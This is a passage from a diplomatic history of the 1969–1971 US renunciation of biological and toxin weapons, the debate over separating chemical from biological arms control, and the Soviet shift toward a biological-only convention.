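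Laird's remarks best explain why chemical and biological weapons came to be treated separately. "We are falling into a bad trap," he said, by treating the two together. He argued that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and that the United States needed chemical weapons for deterrence but was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. He wanted to renounce biological warfare, keep research and immunisation, and give the government a simple public case for chemical weapons and a plan for Congress. The day before, he had told Kissinger on the telephone that nobody could support biological warfare, but people could support biological research.

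Laird supported giving up biological weapons partly as a way to keep chemical ones. In his talking points for the meeting, he recommended that the United States give up offensive biological weapons but keep its ability to retaliate with chemical weapons and its chemical stocks in Europe. At the meeting, DuBridge agreed that chemical weapons were a deterrent and said he would rather see the country turn to chemical warfare than to nuclear. Kissinger's briefing paper recommended keeping the lethal chemical stocks, including those in West Germany. One argument it listed, which nobody made about biological weapons, was that giving up the stocks unilaterally would throw away "a valuable bargaining counter" in arms control talks.

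It is unclear how much the motive mattered to Nixon himself. He said little at the meeting except to ask questions, and his public remarks concentrated on the dangers of germ warfare and on peace. He was certainly interested in the credit. Wampler relates, from the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, that the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved such a result because Johnson lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. The scientists' reasons would probably have been enough to end the biological programme, but Laird's reasoning better explains why the government worked so hard to keep the two kinds of weapon apart.

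### The decision of 25 November

Nixon announced the renunciation on the morning of 25 November, after meeting congressional leaders. Kissinger had told the British ambassador the day before. The official text places the announcement in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, though some accounts place it at Fort Detrick. Nixon said biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations.

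The secret orders went out the same day in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. Its first item made a change Laird had been requesting since the summer: "The term Chemical and Biological Warfare (CBW) will no longer be used." Officials were instead to refer to a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". The rest of the memorandum treated the two programs quite differently.

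| Subject | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No first use of lethal or incapacitating agents; retaliation still allowed | No use of lethal or incapacitating agents |
| Stocks | Kept for deterrence and retaliation, including overseas stocks except those on Okinawa | Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of them |
| Research | No new limit on its purpose | Defensive purposes only, including offensive research needed to plan defences |
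| Not covered | Tear gas and herbicides | Toxins, which the memorandum did not mention |
| Treaties | Geneva Protocol to go to the Senate, with a statement that it does not ban tear gas or herbicides | Association with the "principles and objectives" of the British draft |

The United States had already promised not to use lethal chemicals first. Extending that promise to incapacitating chemicals was new, though the country then had no effective one. In private, officials took the promise rather lightly. At the October meeting, Kissinger assumed that a no-first-use declaration would not trouble the government, since "we could always change our mind". Vannoy pointed out that any force able to retaliate with gas could also use it first. The biological renunciation was harder to reverse because it involved destroying stocks and closing a factory.

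Over the following weeks, Laird worked to establish the new vocabulary. In a memorandum of 9 December he told other departments that the chemical and biological programmes differed in strategy, deterrent value and how retaliation would work, and that joint chemical and biological warfare was inconceivable. Kissinger's staff agreed and proposed that agencies also make the distinction when describing other countries' programmes. The General Assembly, the Geneva committee and the UN's experts had been discussing the two kinds of weapon together all year.

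### The research that remained

NSDM 35 limited biological work to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, but it also allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists needed to understand to develop defences. Scientists have to know, for example, which strains an enemy might choose to design a vaccine, and what an arriving cloud of the agent looks like to build an alarm. Much of the October meeting had been about this overlap between offensive and defensive work. Vannoy had said that the services would need offensive weapons to test their defences, and agreed when Kissinger asked whether this made a purely defensive programme pointless.

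The officials looked for a boundary later in the process. Edward Proctor of the CIA suggested that a defensive programme would make no preparations for mass production. McRae proposed leaving out "engineering development", the work that turns a laboratory culture into something a factory can make and an aircraft can spray. This was a sensible rule for a government managing its own laboratories, but much less helpful to a foreign government, which would see only that secret work on dangerous organisms was continuing.

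It was also hard to reconcile with the British draft treaty that Nixon had just endorsed, which banned research aimed at making prohibited agents. Kissinger asked in October whether the draft would allow offensive research for defensive purposes, and Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who had run the interagency study, said no. When Nixon asked the council in November whether it allowed defensive research, Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said it was hard to be sure, while William Rogers, the Secretary of State, thought the language was flexible enough. The Americans avoided settling the question by endorsing the draft's principles and leaving its specific provisions for later.

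In July 1970, Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff reported that nobody clearly understood whether the new policy required any classified biological research, and cited Kissinger's own statements as evidence of the confusion. The first annual review, in February 1971, found one area that might need secrecy: the characteristics of warning systems, which an enemy could exploit if he knew them.

### Toxins

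On 16 December 1969, a few weeks after the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that agencies disagreed about whether Nixon's statement covered toxins. The United States had just given them up if they were biological weapons, but could keep them for retaliation if they were chemical weapons.

The American stock of toxins was small. Guhin counted 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, a bacterial poison that incapacitates. The stock also included tiny quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom for research. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further work. Guhin recommended calling toxins chemicals and judging them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the classification because toxins cannot reproduce, and he thought the ability to reproduce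 was the essential feature of a biological agent. On 31 December, Kissinger ordered another study through *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

DuBridge's definition is scientifically hard to fault, and Sweden and Britain had both used reproduction to distinguish biological weapons. But according to Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard, the United States could not yet make toxins by chemical synthesis and had to grow the bacteria that produced them. To keep toxin weapons, it would therefore have had to keep a biological production plant like Pine Bluff, three months after announcing that it was giving up biological weapons. An outsider could not easily have told such a plant from one that made germ weapons.

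Officials considered three options:

- **Keep toxins however they were made.** The Joint Chiefs wanted to be free to develop and stockpile toxins from either biological processes or chemical synthesis.
- **Keep only synthesised toxins.** The United States would give up toxins grown in organisms and do research on making them as ordinary chemicals. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, preferred this because the military would no longer need biological production at Pine Bluff, which would satisfy most of the critics. Packard's account of the Pentagon's civilian position also supported research into synthesis.
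- **Renounce all toxin weapons.** Only defensive research would continue. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended this.

DuBridge's choice would have made the legality of a toxin weapon depend on how the toxin was produced. A synthesised toxin would poison people in the same way as one from bacteria, and an investigator who found a filled shell might be unable to tell which it contained. His choice would also have reserved a right to weapons that the United States did not know how to make.

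Kissinger worried that giving up toxins would call chemical weapons into question, because critics could then fairly ask why the government should renounce one class of poison but keep nerve gas. Laird had been trying to break that connection. Smith answered that renouncing even synthesised toxins would not affect the United States' ability to insist on separate negotiations for biological weapons, or on verification for other chemical agents. He thought the other two options might do serious political damage, because either would undermine the November announcement.

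Nixon sided with Smith, and on 14 February 1970 the United States extended its renunciation to all toxin weapons. A formal order six days later made clear that this included toxins produced by synthesis. Toxins were grouped with biological weapons, although the government's own scientists classed them as chemicals. They had little military value, and keeping them would have made people doubt a popular decision. Neither reason depended on whether the agent was alive. Nerve gas, another non-living poison, stayed in the arsenal because the armed services valued it.

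### Carrying out the decision

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy the biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, including 220 pounds of anthrax. The plan would also cut the biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. DuBridge had asked for good publicity for the destruction so that other countries would keep believing in the new policy. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile.

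In 1975 a Senate committee heard evidence that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's orders. An inventory found in a CIA building listed 100 grams of anthrax. No treaty yet required the American renunciation and no state had agreed to inspect it, so the violation came to light only because Congress investigated the intelligence agencies for other reasons. The quantities were tiny compared with the weapons the Army destroyed. Even so, Nixon could not be certain that everyone in his own government had followed his clear orders, which makes Britain's plan for a treaty without routine inspection look more optimistic.

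### What it did to the negotiations

The decision gave Britain's proposal its first powerful supporter. Nixon noted in his announcement that only Canada had backed it until then. According to Kissinger's briefing paper, the United States could support the convention if it kept only defensive research, but under any other policy it would have to oppose the draft or demand major changes. The Geneva committee made no progress without both superpowers, so the end of the American programme removed one of the two largest obstacles to a biological treaty.

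By acting alone, the United States promised biological disarmament without requiring anything of the Soviet Union, but it is hard to see what it could have obtained by bargaining. Vannoy had told the October meeting that the United States held no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological agents, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs already wanted to keep only defensive research. The Soviet Union was demanding a ban on both chemical and biological weapons and had rejected international inspection for decades, so it probably would not have opened its laboratories in exchange for the closure of Pine Bluff. A threat to build up the biological arsenal might have given the United States more leverage, but the minutes record no such proposal.

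More importantly, a unilateral limit weakened the main American objection to the British plan, which was that compliance could not be verified. In October Vannoy had said that, without on-site inspection, the United States had no ability at all to find out whether another country could produce biological weapons, and Proctor of the CIA agreed. William Cargo of the State Department then observed that the problem was less acute if the United States was going to confine itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen concluded that, after a unilateral limit, Washington could argue for the treaty "for what we would get out of it". A country that intends to disarm regardless gives up nothing more by signing, so it gains even from a weak treaty that restrains a few other states.

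One can reasonably argue, against Pedersen, that a country that has destroyed its own weapons has more reason to find out whether its rivals have done the same, because it can no longer retaliate with the same weapons. Pedersen's reasoning holds only if undetected cheating would do little harm, and American officials believed it would do little because the United States had nuclear weapons. That was plausible for an open attack by the Soviet Union but less so for a secret one, because a president cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons until he knows who released the disease. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency had said at the same meeting that secret attack was the best use of biological weapons.

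The government did not formally abandon its demands for verification. Kissinger had recommended supporting the British draft in principle if the verification question could be answered satisfactorily, and he noted in his paper that no one wanted to accept the text as it stood. Some officials feared that any association with the draft would weaken American opposition to unverifiable provisions in other arms control proposals. But the United States was now bargaining for inspection with little to lose if it failed to get it.

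Their support also did not answer the complaint that was holding the British plan back. Spiers had told the October meeting that the plan lacked backing mainly because it separated biological from chemical weapons. Many governments suspected that a separate treaty would let the big powers keep their chemical weapons. Laird had argued for separation on exactly those grounds. These governments could not read the minutes recording his argument, but they could see that Nixon had given up biological weapons and kept chemical ones.

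## The case for one treaty and the deadlock of 1969–1970

### The socialist draft of September 1969

The Soviet Union answered the British plan on 19 September 1969 with a draft treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. Nine governments sponsored it: the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Romania and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine, which had their own seats at the UN. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, signed for the Soviet Union. The sponsors sent the draft to the General Assembly, although the Geneva committee was already discussing Britain's. Nixon's review was unfinished, so the State Department had to give American delegates interim instructions for the debate.

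The text, printed in the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1969), had eight short articles. Parties would promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire chemical or biological weapons. They would destroy existing stocks, or convert them to peaceful uses, within a period that the sponsors left blank. Each government would pass the necessary laws and answer for the conduct of its citizens and companies at home and abroad. The sponsors relied on the Geneva Protocol, which they reaffirmed in the preamble, to cover the use of the weapons. Parties would consult one another if problems arose. The draft did not define a chemical weapon, provide for inspections or include a procedure for complaints.

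### Pressure for a chemical ban

The best argument for a single treaty was that a biological ban would make a chemical one harder to get. Roshchin said in July 1969 that separation would postpone a chemical ban indefinitely. When the socialist draft came before the General Assembly, the Soviet representative added that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the U.S. Department of State.

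Roshchin explained how this might happen in a speech on 2 September 1970, recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-Third Meeting* (1970). He argued that governments that wanted to keep chemical weapons faced public demands to ban both chemical and biological weapons. A treaty banning only biological weapons would, in his view, make their position easier to defend. He also quoted Khallaf, the Egyptian delegate, who thought that while governments dealt with biological weapons, they would keep developing and stockpiling chemical ones, making a chemical ban harder to achieve every day.

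This is a case for issue linkage, which means making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. Few governments wanted to defend biological weapons, so a treaty that covered both kinds could use the revulsion against them to help eliminate chemical weapons. If governments banned biological weapons first, they might lose that help. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith, because ministers who have just signed one disarmament treaty may turn to other business.

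Leonard, the American delegate, had replied to the Soviet case a few days before Roshchin's speech, as recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He asked which country would make more chemical weapons because it had promised to give up biological ones. The United States had produced no biological weapons since Nixon's announcement and was not producing lethal chemical weapons either. The two kinds of weapon had different military functions, so an army could not make up for losing one by building more of the other.

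Leonard was probably right that armies would not replace biological weapons with chemical ones, but Roshchin was mainly worried about losing public pressure for a chemical ban. Leonard said that a biological treaty would encourage the United States to work towards a chemical one, but in the same speech he said that nobody knew "whether or when" a chemical ban would be possible. Roshchin took this to mean never. The chemical treaty took another two decades, though that does not prove that separation caused the delay.

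Linkage works only if the other side badly wants the agreement being withheld, a weakness that neither man discussed. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and would lose little without a treaty, so the Soviet Union could not put much pressure on it by refusing to sign one. Meanwhile, every other country remained free to develop biological weapons.

### The weapon that armies were using

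Many non-aligned governments objected that Britain had picked the wrong weapon. *Possible Comments on BW*, a set of American talking points for a scientific expert dated 20 July 1970, summarised their view. These governments did not think biological weapons were a significant military threat, and many could not understand why any state would want something so dangerous to its owner. They feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would waste the chance to deal with chemical weapons, which they considered more important. Khallaf said everyone agreed that biological weapons were less likely to be used. Roshchin pointed to the American use of herbicides in Vietnam.

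The talking points advised the expert to reply that many countries could already make biological weapons, a fairly cheap means of mass destruction. An attacker could use them for sabotage or a massive first strike. Scientists had recently artificially replicated the DNA of a virus, and such discoveries might lead to agents against which there was no reasonable defence.

The Americans were therefore arguing that biological weapons were safe to give up but too dangerous to leave without a treaty. The two claims were consistent, since a germ that is too slow for retaliation may still suit a surprise attack. But the American case for urgency depended largely on possible future threats, while the non-aligned states were worried about chemicals that an army was already using.

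The two sides also disagreed about whether chemical weapons were weapons of mass destruction. Soviet-bloc delegates said that both chemical and biological weapons were, so one treaty should cover them together. Leonard answered that an incapacitating gas was not a weapon of mass destruction. He added that nuclear weapons certainly were, yet nobody proposed waiting for their abolition before dealing with the other weapons.

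The World Health Organization had estimated what chemical and biological weapons could do to a city (reproduced in Goldblat 1971, the SIPRI history of the negotiations). In favourable weather, four tons of the nerve agent VX might kill between 50,000 and 180,000 people over about six square kilometres. A single bomber spreading 50 kilograms of dried anthrax might kill tens to hundreds of thousands over an area far larger than twenty square kilometres. By these estimates, nerve agents could cause mass destruction, as the Soviet delegates said. The estimates also support the American claim that only biological weapons could practically be used over vast areas, since the VX attack would take about 80 times as much agent by weight as the anthrax attack and cover a smaller area.

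### The Geneva Protocol

The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states also had a legal argument. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both kinds of weapon, and Roshchin listed later agreements that also covered both, including the peace treaties after the Second World War, the 1954 agreement on West Germany's arms and the 1955 treaty with Austria. If governments banned the possession of biological weapons alone, others might conclude that those governments accepted chemical weapons. Josef Winiewicz, Poland's deputy foreign minister, warned in April 1970 that leaving gas out would indirectly justify its continued use.

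Leonard called the claim that a biological treaty would undermine the Protocol "incomprehensible". In his view, abolishing either weapon would strengthen the Protocol, because a state that had destroyed its stocks of that weapon would be less likely to use it.

He was legally right, because the British draft left obligations under the Protocol intact. The critics worried, with some reason, about how governments would interpret the Protocol afterwards. Britain had already declared CS gas outside the Protocol, and on 19 August 1970 Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate with a statement that it allowed tear gas and herbicides in war. The two main supporters of separation were narrowing the existing ban on chemical weapons while asking others to trust them to negotiate a wider one. Natorf, the Polish delegate, said some delegations thought the CS decision had considerably damaged Britain's credibility.

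The concern about weakening the Protocol also predated the British plan, so the plan's critics had not invented it to embarrass Britain. In 1967 Malta told the UN that the Protocol was obsolete and asked for an extensive revision. According to Goldblat, the Soviet Union, its allies and Sweden criticised the idea because they thought it might weaken the existing ban.

### Could anyone check a chemical ban?

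Western governments objected to the socialist draft mainly because nobody could verify compliance with it. In 1969, NATO's *Report by the Chairman of the Political Committee at Senior Level* had described disagreement over adequate verification as one of the principal obstacles to disarmament. The United States, with some help from Japan, prepared a series of detailed papers for the Geneva committee on how hard it was to verify a chemical ban with the techniques then available. Leonard cited an American paper of 16 July 1970 to argue that it was extremely hard to tell, from photographs for example, how much chemical agent an industrial country had made.

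He also could not tell what the socialist draft prohibited. If "chemical weapons" meant only filled shells and bombs, a country could keep unlimited quantities of nerve agent in tanks. If the term covered every chemical that could be used to kill, it would include chlorine and phosgene, which also have industrial uses. The chlorine used at Ypres in 1915 had come from the factory in ordinary industrial containers. Roshchin had said that the treaty would eliminate all chemical weapons, so Leonard asked whether more than sixty countries would have to destroy the tear gas they used to keep order at home.

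Leonard thought undetected cheating would matter because chemical weapons were useful in battle. The Soviet Union had argued that the threat of retaliation helped to prevent gas warfare in the Second World War, and he inferred from this that it must hold substantial stocks. Under the socialist draft, the United States could not know whether Moscow had destroyed all of its stocks or only some. He called this an "act of faith". But he admitted that he did not know what would count as adequate verification, and said that only serious study by many countries could provide an answer.

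Natorf was unimpressed by the technical papers. He said the experts always ended up supporting their own governments, and that his side could as easily list the difficulties of verifying a biological ban, as Czechoslovakia had done in July. This was a good point, and Porter had conceded as much for Britain a year earlier. Leonard called biological weapons a "relatively simple disarmament problem". They were simpler because the United States no longer wanted them and thought it could tolerate some cheating by others, though they were no easier to inspect.

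Hungary, Mongolia and Poland tried to meet the criticism in 1970 by proposing a new clause for the socialist draft. The clause would have let a party that suspected a violation complain to the UN Security Council, which could then investigate. The nine sponsors submitted a revised draft to the General Assembly on 23 October.

According to the CIA, most of the Geneva committee disliked the clause because a great power might veto an investigation. Leonard said that states could already complain to the Council without a new treaty. A government also needs some evidence before it can complain, and it might not learn of a secret factory until too late.

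Roshchin asked why the Americans accepted a similar clause in the British draft, and the inconsistency was real. Britain's procedure was more detailed, but it also sent complaints about production to the Council, where they faced the same veto. The Americans could defend their position only by arguing that a violation would do less harm under a biological treaty. Roshchin also noted that the United States had halted its own production without asking for any international check, but a government does not need inspectors to know what its own factories are producing.

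Leonard also objected to the rules for bringing the treaty into force. Every permanent member of the Security Council would have to ratify it first, including France, which was not taking part in the Geneva talks. The partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had required ratification by only three great powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He suggested that the Soviet Union might not consider the matter quite as urgent as it claimed.

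### The twelve non-aligned states

On 25 August 1970 the twelve non-aligned members of the Geneva committee circulated a joint memorandum. They wrote that it was "essential" for chemical and biological weapons to "continue to be dealt with together" in any steps to ban their production and eliminate them. They also wanted verification to combine national and international measures. Leonard did not mention the memorandum in his speech two days later, and Roshchin accused him of treating the dispute as one between the superpowers alone. Natorf claimed that only the United States and its closest allies supported the British draft.

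Roshchin welcomed the memorandum as support for the Soviet position, and it did support that position on the main question. But the passage he quoted did not require both bans to take effect on the same day. This left some room for a compromise, which several of the twelve had already been looking for.

Sweden had been fairly encouraging about the British draft in 1969, and it later described the American renunciation as the only true disarmament measure since the war. But it joined the other non-aligned states in asking for biological and chemical weapons to be dealt with together. The CIA reported that chemical weapons were one of Myrdal's key concerns and expected her delegation to give the United States "a rough time" over them.

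Sweden took the verification problem more seriously than the Soviet Union did. Natorf thought the Swedish idea of verification by challenge could work if properly applied, and gave the example of Nigeria, where an international commission had dismissed an accusation of genocide during the civil war. Sweden also used the American and Japanese studies as models for a paper on verifying disarmament agreements in general. It revived a proposal for an international disarmament organisation to police such agreements, though the CIA doubted that the proposal would be considered.

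Mexico suggested that all states immediately renounce biological weapons in their own declarations, which would become binding when governments reached an agreement on both chemical and biological weapons. This would have brought some early biological disarmament while keeping the link to chemical weapons. Khallaf was sceptical of relying on declarations because they were not strictly binding and, if each government chose its own wording, the differences might make a treaty harder to write.

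In December 1970 the General Assembly passed a resolution on chemical and biological weapons by 113 votes to none, with two abstentions. The deadlock in Geneva continued because neither superpower had yet accepted the other's approach.

### Morocco's compromise

Morocco proposed the most direct compromise in a July 1970 working paper. A single treaty would ban both biological and chemical weapons. The biological ban could take effect first, and the chemical ban would follow only after governments had solved the problem of verification.

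The plan gave both sides much of what they said they wanted. The Soviet Union and the non-aligned states would get one treaty and a legal commitment to give up chemical weapons. The Western governments would get an early biological ban and could keep their gas until they could check that others had destroyed theirs. The CIA thought the American and Japanese papers had influenced the proposal, so the studies that the Soviet bloc dismissed as excuses had apparently persuaded at least one non-aligned government that checking was a real difficulty.

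Soviet officials showed particular interest in Morocco's plan, but the CIA thought Moscow was unlikely to move towards the plan more openly while it could still score propaganda points over chemical weapons. As long as the Soviet Union supported an immediate ban on both chemical and biological weapons, it could blame the Americans for the delay.

Propaganda is probably only part of the explanation. Someone would have had to decide when the verification problem was solved. If the United States could block that decision, it could postpone the chemical ban indefinitely, and the treaty would offer little more than Britain's promise to keep negotiating. If a majority of the parties could decide, the United States might have to destroy its chemical weapons before it trusted the inspections. It was unlikely to accept that when its own delegate could not say what adequate verification would look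 like.

The plan was awkward for the Soviet Union too. Accepting it would have meant conceding the American position that chemical disarmament had to wait for verification. Any solution acceptable to the United States would probably have involved inspectors on Soviet territory. Morocco's plan put both kinds of weapon in one document, but the superpowers still disagreed about inspection, and neither had much reason to prefer Morocco's plan to its own.

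### The outlook in February 1971

The CIA finished its memorandum on the Geneva committee on 16 February 1971, a week before the next session. Soviet officials had told the Americans several times that they could accept a treaty on biological weapons alone if the United States stopped using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and ratified the Geneva Protocol.

Neither condition concerned biological weapons or required the United States to destroy any chemical ones. In public Roshchin had rejected "the whole idea" of separation, but in private his government was apparently willing to accept it in return for American concessions on the use of chemicals. The conditions suggest that the Soviet Union cared about the Protocol and Vietnam, and that its demand for a single treaty was at least partly a bargaining position. The non-aligned states were therefore relying on a partner that might abandon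 them, though this doesn't make the arguments for a single treaty wrong.

The CIA expected the coming session to make "at best only limited progress" towards controls on biological weapons. It predicted considerable pressure for something better than a right of appeal to the Security Council. But it thought the longer-term prospects for a biological agreement were "very good". It judged that most delegates probably expected the wider political climate to matter, especially the strategic arms talks and the wars in Indochina and the Middle East.

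Nothing in public suggested that the Soviet Union was about to change its position. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists a Reuters headline from 20 February, "Soviets to Press for Gas Germs Ban". The session opened three days later, and within five weeks the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty that left out chemical weapons.

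## The Soviet reversal and the drafting of the treaty, 1971

### The draft of 30 March

The Geneva committee reconvened on 23 February 1971, and at the start of the session the Soviet delegation again called for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March it tabled a draft convention that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The delegation said the Soviet Union still wanted to eliminate chemical weapons but was ready to agree on the narrower convention as a "first possible step", according to the committee's report to the General Assembly (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1971).

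The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) contains the text, with a few small corrections from April. Much of the text followed the British draft. Parties would not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless the types and quantities suited disease prevention or another peaceful purpose. They would have three months to destroy or convert what they already held. A party that found another in breach could complain to the Security Council, and all parties would have to cooperate with any investigation the Council began.

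The sponsors left out Britain's proposed bans on use and on research aimed at making weapons, as well as its proposals for the UN Secretary-General to investigate when a country said it had been attacked and for other countries to help the victim. They went further than Britain had in 1969 by covering toxins, which the first British draft did not, and by promising negotiations on "prohibiting the development, production and stockpiling" of chemical weapons. Porter had refused to mention production and possession in the equivalent British clause.

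The Soviet Union no longer insisted on a single treaty, but it still pressed its argument about Vietnam. In the preamble, the sponsors cited General Assembly resolutions condemning the use of "any chemical and any biological means of warfare", chiefly the Swedish resolution of 1969, which treated tear gas and herbicides as forbidden. In one of the articles, they described the Geneva Protocol as embodying generally recognised rules of international law. A government that signed this text would find it harder to claim that the Protocol allowed tear gas.

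A UN official in Geneva described the reactions in a private letter to Meselson on 6 April (United Nations Office at Geneva, 1971). The Americans and British were elated, though worried about the references to the 1969 resolution, and the British delegate had said so publicly that morning. Mexico, Sweden and several other non-aligned countries were disappointed and even irritated, as was Japan. They had supported the demand for one treaty and felt that the Soviet Union had undercut them. In London, the Foreign Office minister Joseph Godber told the Commons that Moscow had accepted the basis Britain had been advocating since 1968, according to Hansard. He denied that this meant any retreat on chemical weapons.

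### Why Moscow changed its position

Guhin gave the earliest American explanation on the day of the draft. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, he told Kissinger that the Soviets had apparently acted on the assumption, among others, that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. Roshchin had hinted earlier that ratification would make such a shift possible, and the CIA had reported a similar Soviet condition in February. Nixon had sent the Protocol to the Senate the previous August, so it was reasonable to expect ratification soon.

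The timing of events in Washington counts against this explanation. Late in March, Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and reports circulated that the committee might delay the Protocol for some time. According to the UN official's letter, American and British delegates in Geneva feared that the delay would make the Soviet Union less likely to accept a treaty on biological weapons alone. The official told them he did not believe the Soviet attitude depended on ratification at all. The following Monday, 29 March, the Soviet delegation handed over its new draft.

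A senior member of that delegation had also told the official that the United States would do better to delay ratification than to ratify with its exceptions for tear gas and herbicides. Myrdal agreed. If the Soviet government shared its delegate's view, it would not have made concessions to obtain ratification on Nixon's terms. On 17 May an arms control researcher in Stockholm wrote to Meselson that the matter would apparently not be settled very soon (SIPRI, 1971), and the Soviet Union went on negotiating regardless. Guhin may still have been partly right, since Moscow must have begun work on the draft before the bad news from the Senate, but ratification cannot have been a firm condition.

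The official gave a simpler reason. The Western governments flatly refused to ban chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union and its allies had concluded that a partial agreement was better than none. This matches the Soviet delegation's public statements, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union and its allies reached that conclusion in March 1971, since the West had been refusing for two years.

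Better relations between the superpowers might explain the timing. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Moscow and Washington had been working since 1969 towards what became détente. He quotes the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" because they needed Western credits, agriculture and technology. The two governments were also negotiating limits on strategic nuclear weapons. Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in 1969, and one Soviet general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. The Soviet government therefore had good reason to want quiet relations with the Americans, and a biological treaty was a way to show goodwill without giving up much.

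The Soviet Communist Party also opened its 24th congress in Moscow on 30 March. That spring the Soviet Union proposed a disarmament programme calling for treaties against nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and its delegation later outlined it in Geneva. A new draft treaty would have made the programme look more serious. But neither Guhin nor the UN official mentioned the congress, and the only evidence that it mattered is the coincidence of dates. The evidence that détente mattered is a little better, because Brezhnev's remark shows what he wanted from the West, though he was not talking about the biological treaty.

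The treaty demanded little of the Soviet Union, mainly because it involved no inspectors. Moscow would not consider inspections on its territory until a 1986 conference in Stockholm, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019). The United States would have accepted a chemical treaty only with inspections, whereas Britain had said from the start that a biological treaty could do without them. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the Soviet Union could also veto an investigation. But the British plan had offered these advantages since 1968, so they better explain why Moscow could accept it than why Moscow changed its mind when it did.

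Soviet generals may also have preferred a separate biological treaty because it would let them keep their chemical weapons, a reason much like Laird's in Washington. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer whom Zilinskas quotes, said after the Cold War that his colleagues considered chemical weapons secondary to nuclear ones and meant to use them only in retaliation. But they would not let the United States get ahead, and they kept thousands of tons. A single treaty covering biological and chemical weapons would have taken this arsenal away. The motive is plausible, but Danilevich did not say that anyone made this argument in 1971.

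### The missing Soviet documents

It is harder to tell what the Soviet Union thought it was giving up. According to Zilinskas, most of the highest officials in its Ministry of Defence believed by the late 1960s that nuclear weapons had made biological ones largely redundant. The biological programme was small, and Soviet genetics had barely begun to recover from the decades when the state enforced the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. If these officials decided the matter, they were giving up a weapon they did not much want.

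Others were arguing for a much larger programme at the same time. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Brezhnev, is said to have written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 about the need to apply the new genetics to weapons. This account comes from a defector who had heard about the memorandum from friends but had never read it. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, supported the idea. Zilinskas places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg's US congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), dates the Central Committee's approval to the very end of 1971.

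The difference matters for judging the Soviet draft. If the leadership had already approved the expansion by March, it proposed a treaty it intended to break. If approval came in December, the Soviet Union may have negotiated honestly, or at least without a settled plan, and changed course just as the treaty was finished. The diplomats and the weapons programme may also have had little to do with each other. Zilinskas thinks only a few people even in the General Staff knew about the biological programme, so Roshchin and his colleagues may have known nothing about it.

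Soviet documents that could settle this remain closed. The fullest account, Zilinskas and Leitenberg's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), relies heavily on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian side, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg cites date from 1986 to 1992. An American team interviewed senior Soviet planners in the early 1990s and published two volumes on Soviet strategy, but Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" never appear in them.

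Moscow may also have doubted that the United States had given up its biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work since 1965. According to Leitenberg, they used a double agent after Nixon's announcement to suggest that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, when the treaty talks were well under way. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. It is unknown whether anyone in Moscow had the deception in mind in March.

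The Americans were negotiating with very little knowledge of Soviet weapons. The February 1971 *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* found too little evidence to estimate confidently the size or composition of the Soviet stockpile. It recommended better intelligence and continued efforts to get the British draft adopted.

The most likely explanation on the available evidence combines several of these motives. The Soviet Union had failed for two years to get a chemical ban, the biological treaty required almost nothing of it, and improving relations with Washington gave it a reason to want an agreement soon. Hopes for American ratification may have helped, but they were fading when the Soviet Union acted.

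### From the Soviet draft to the joint draft of August

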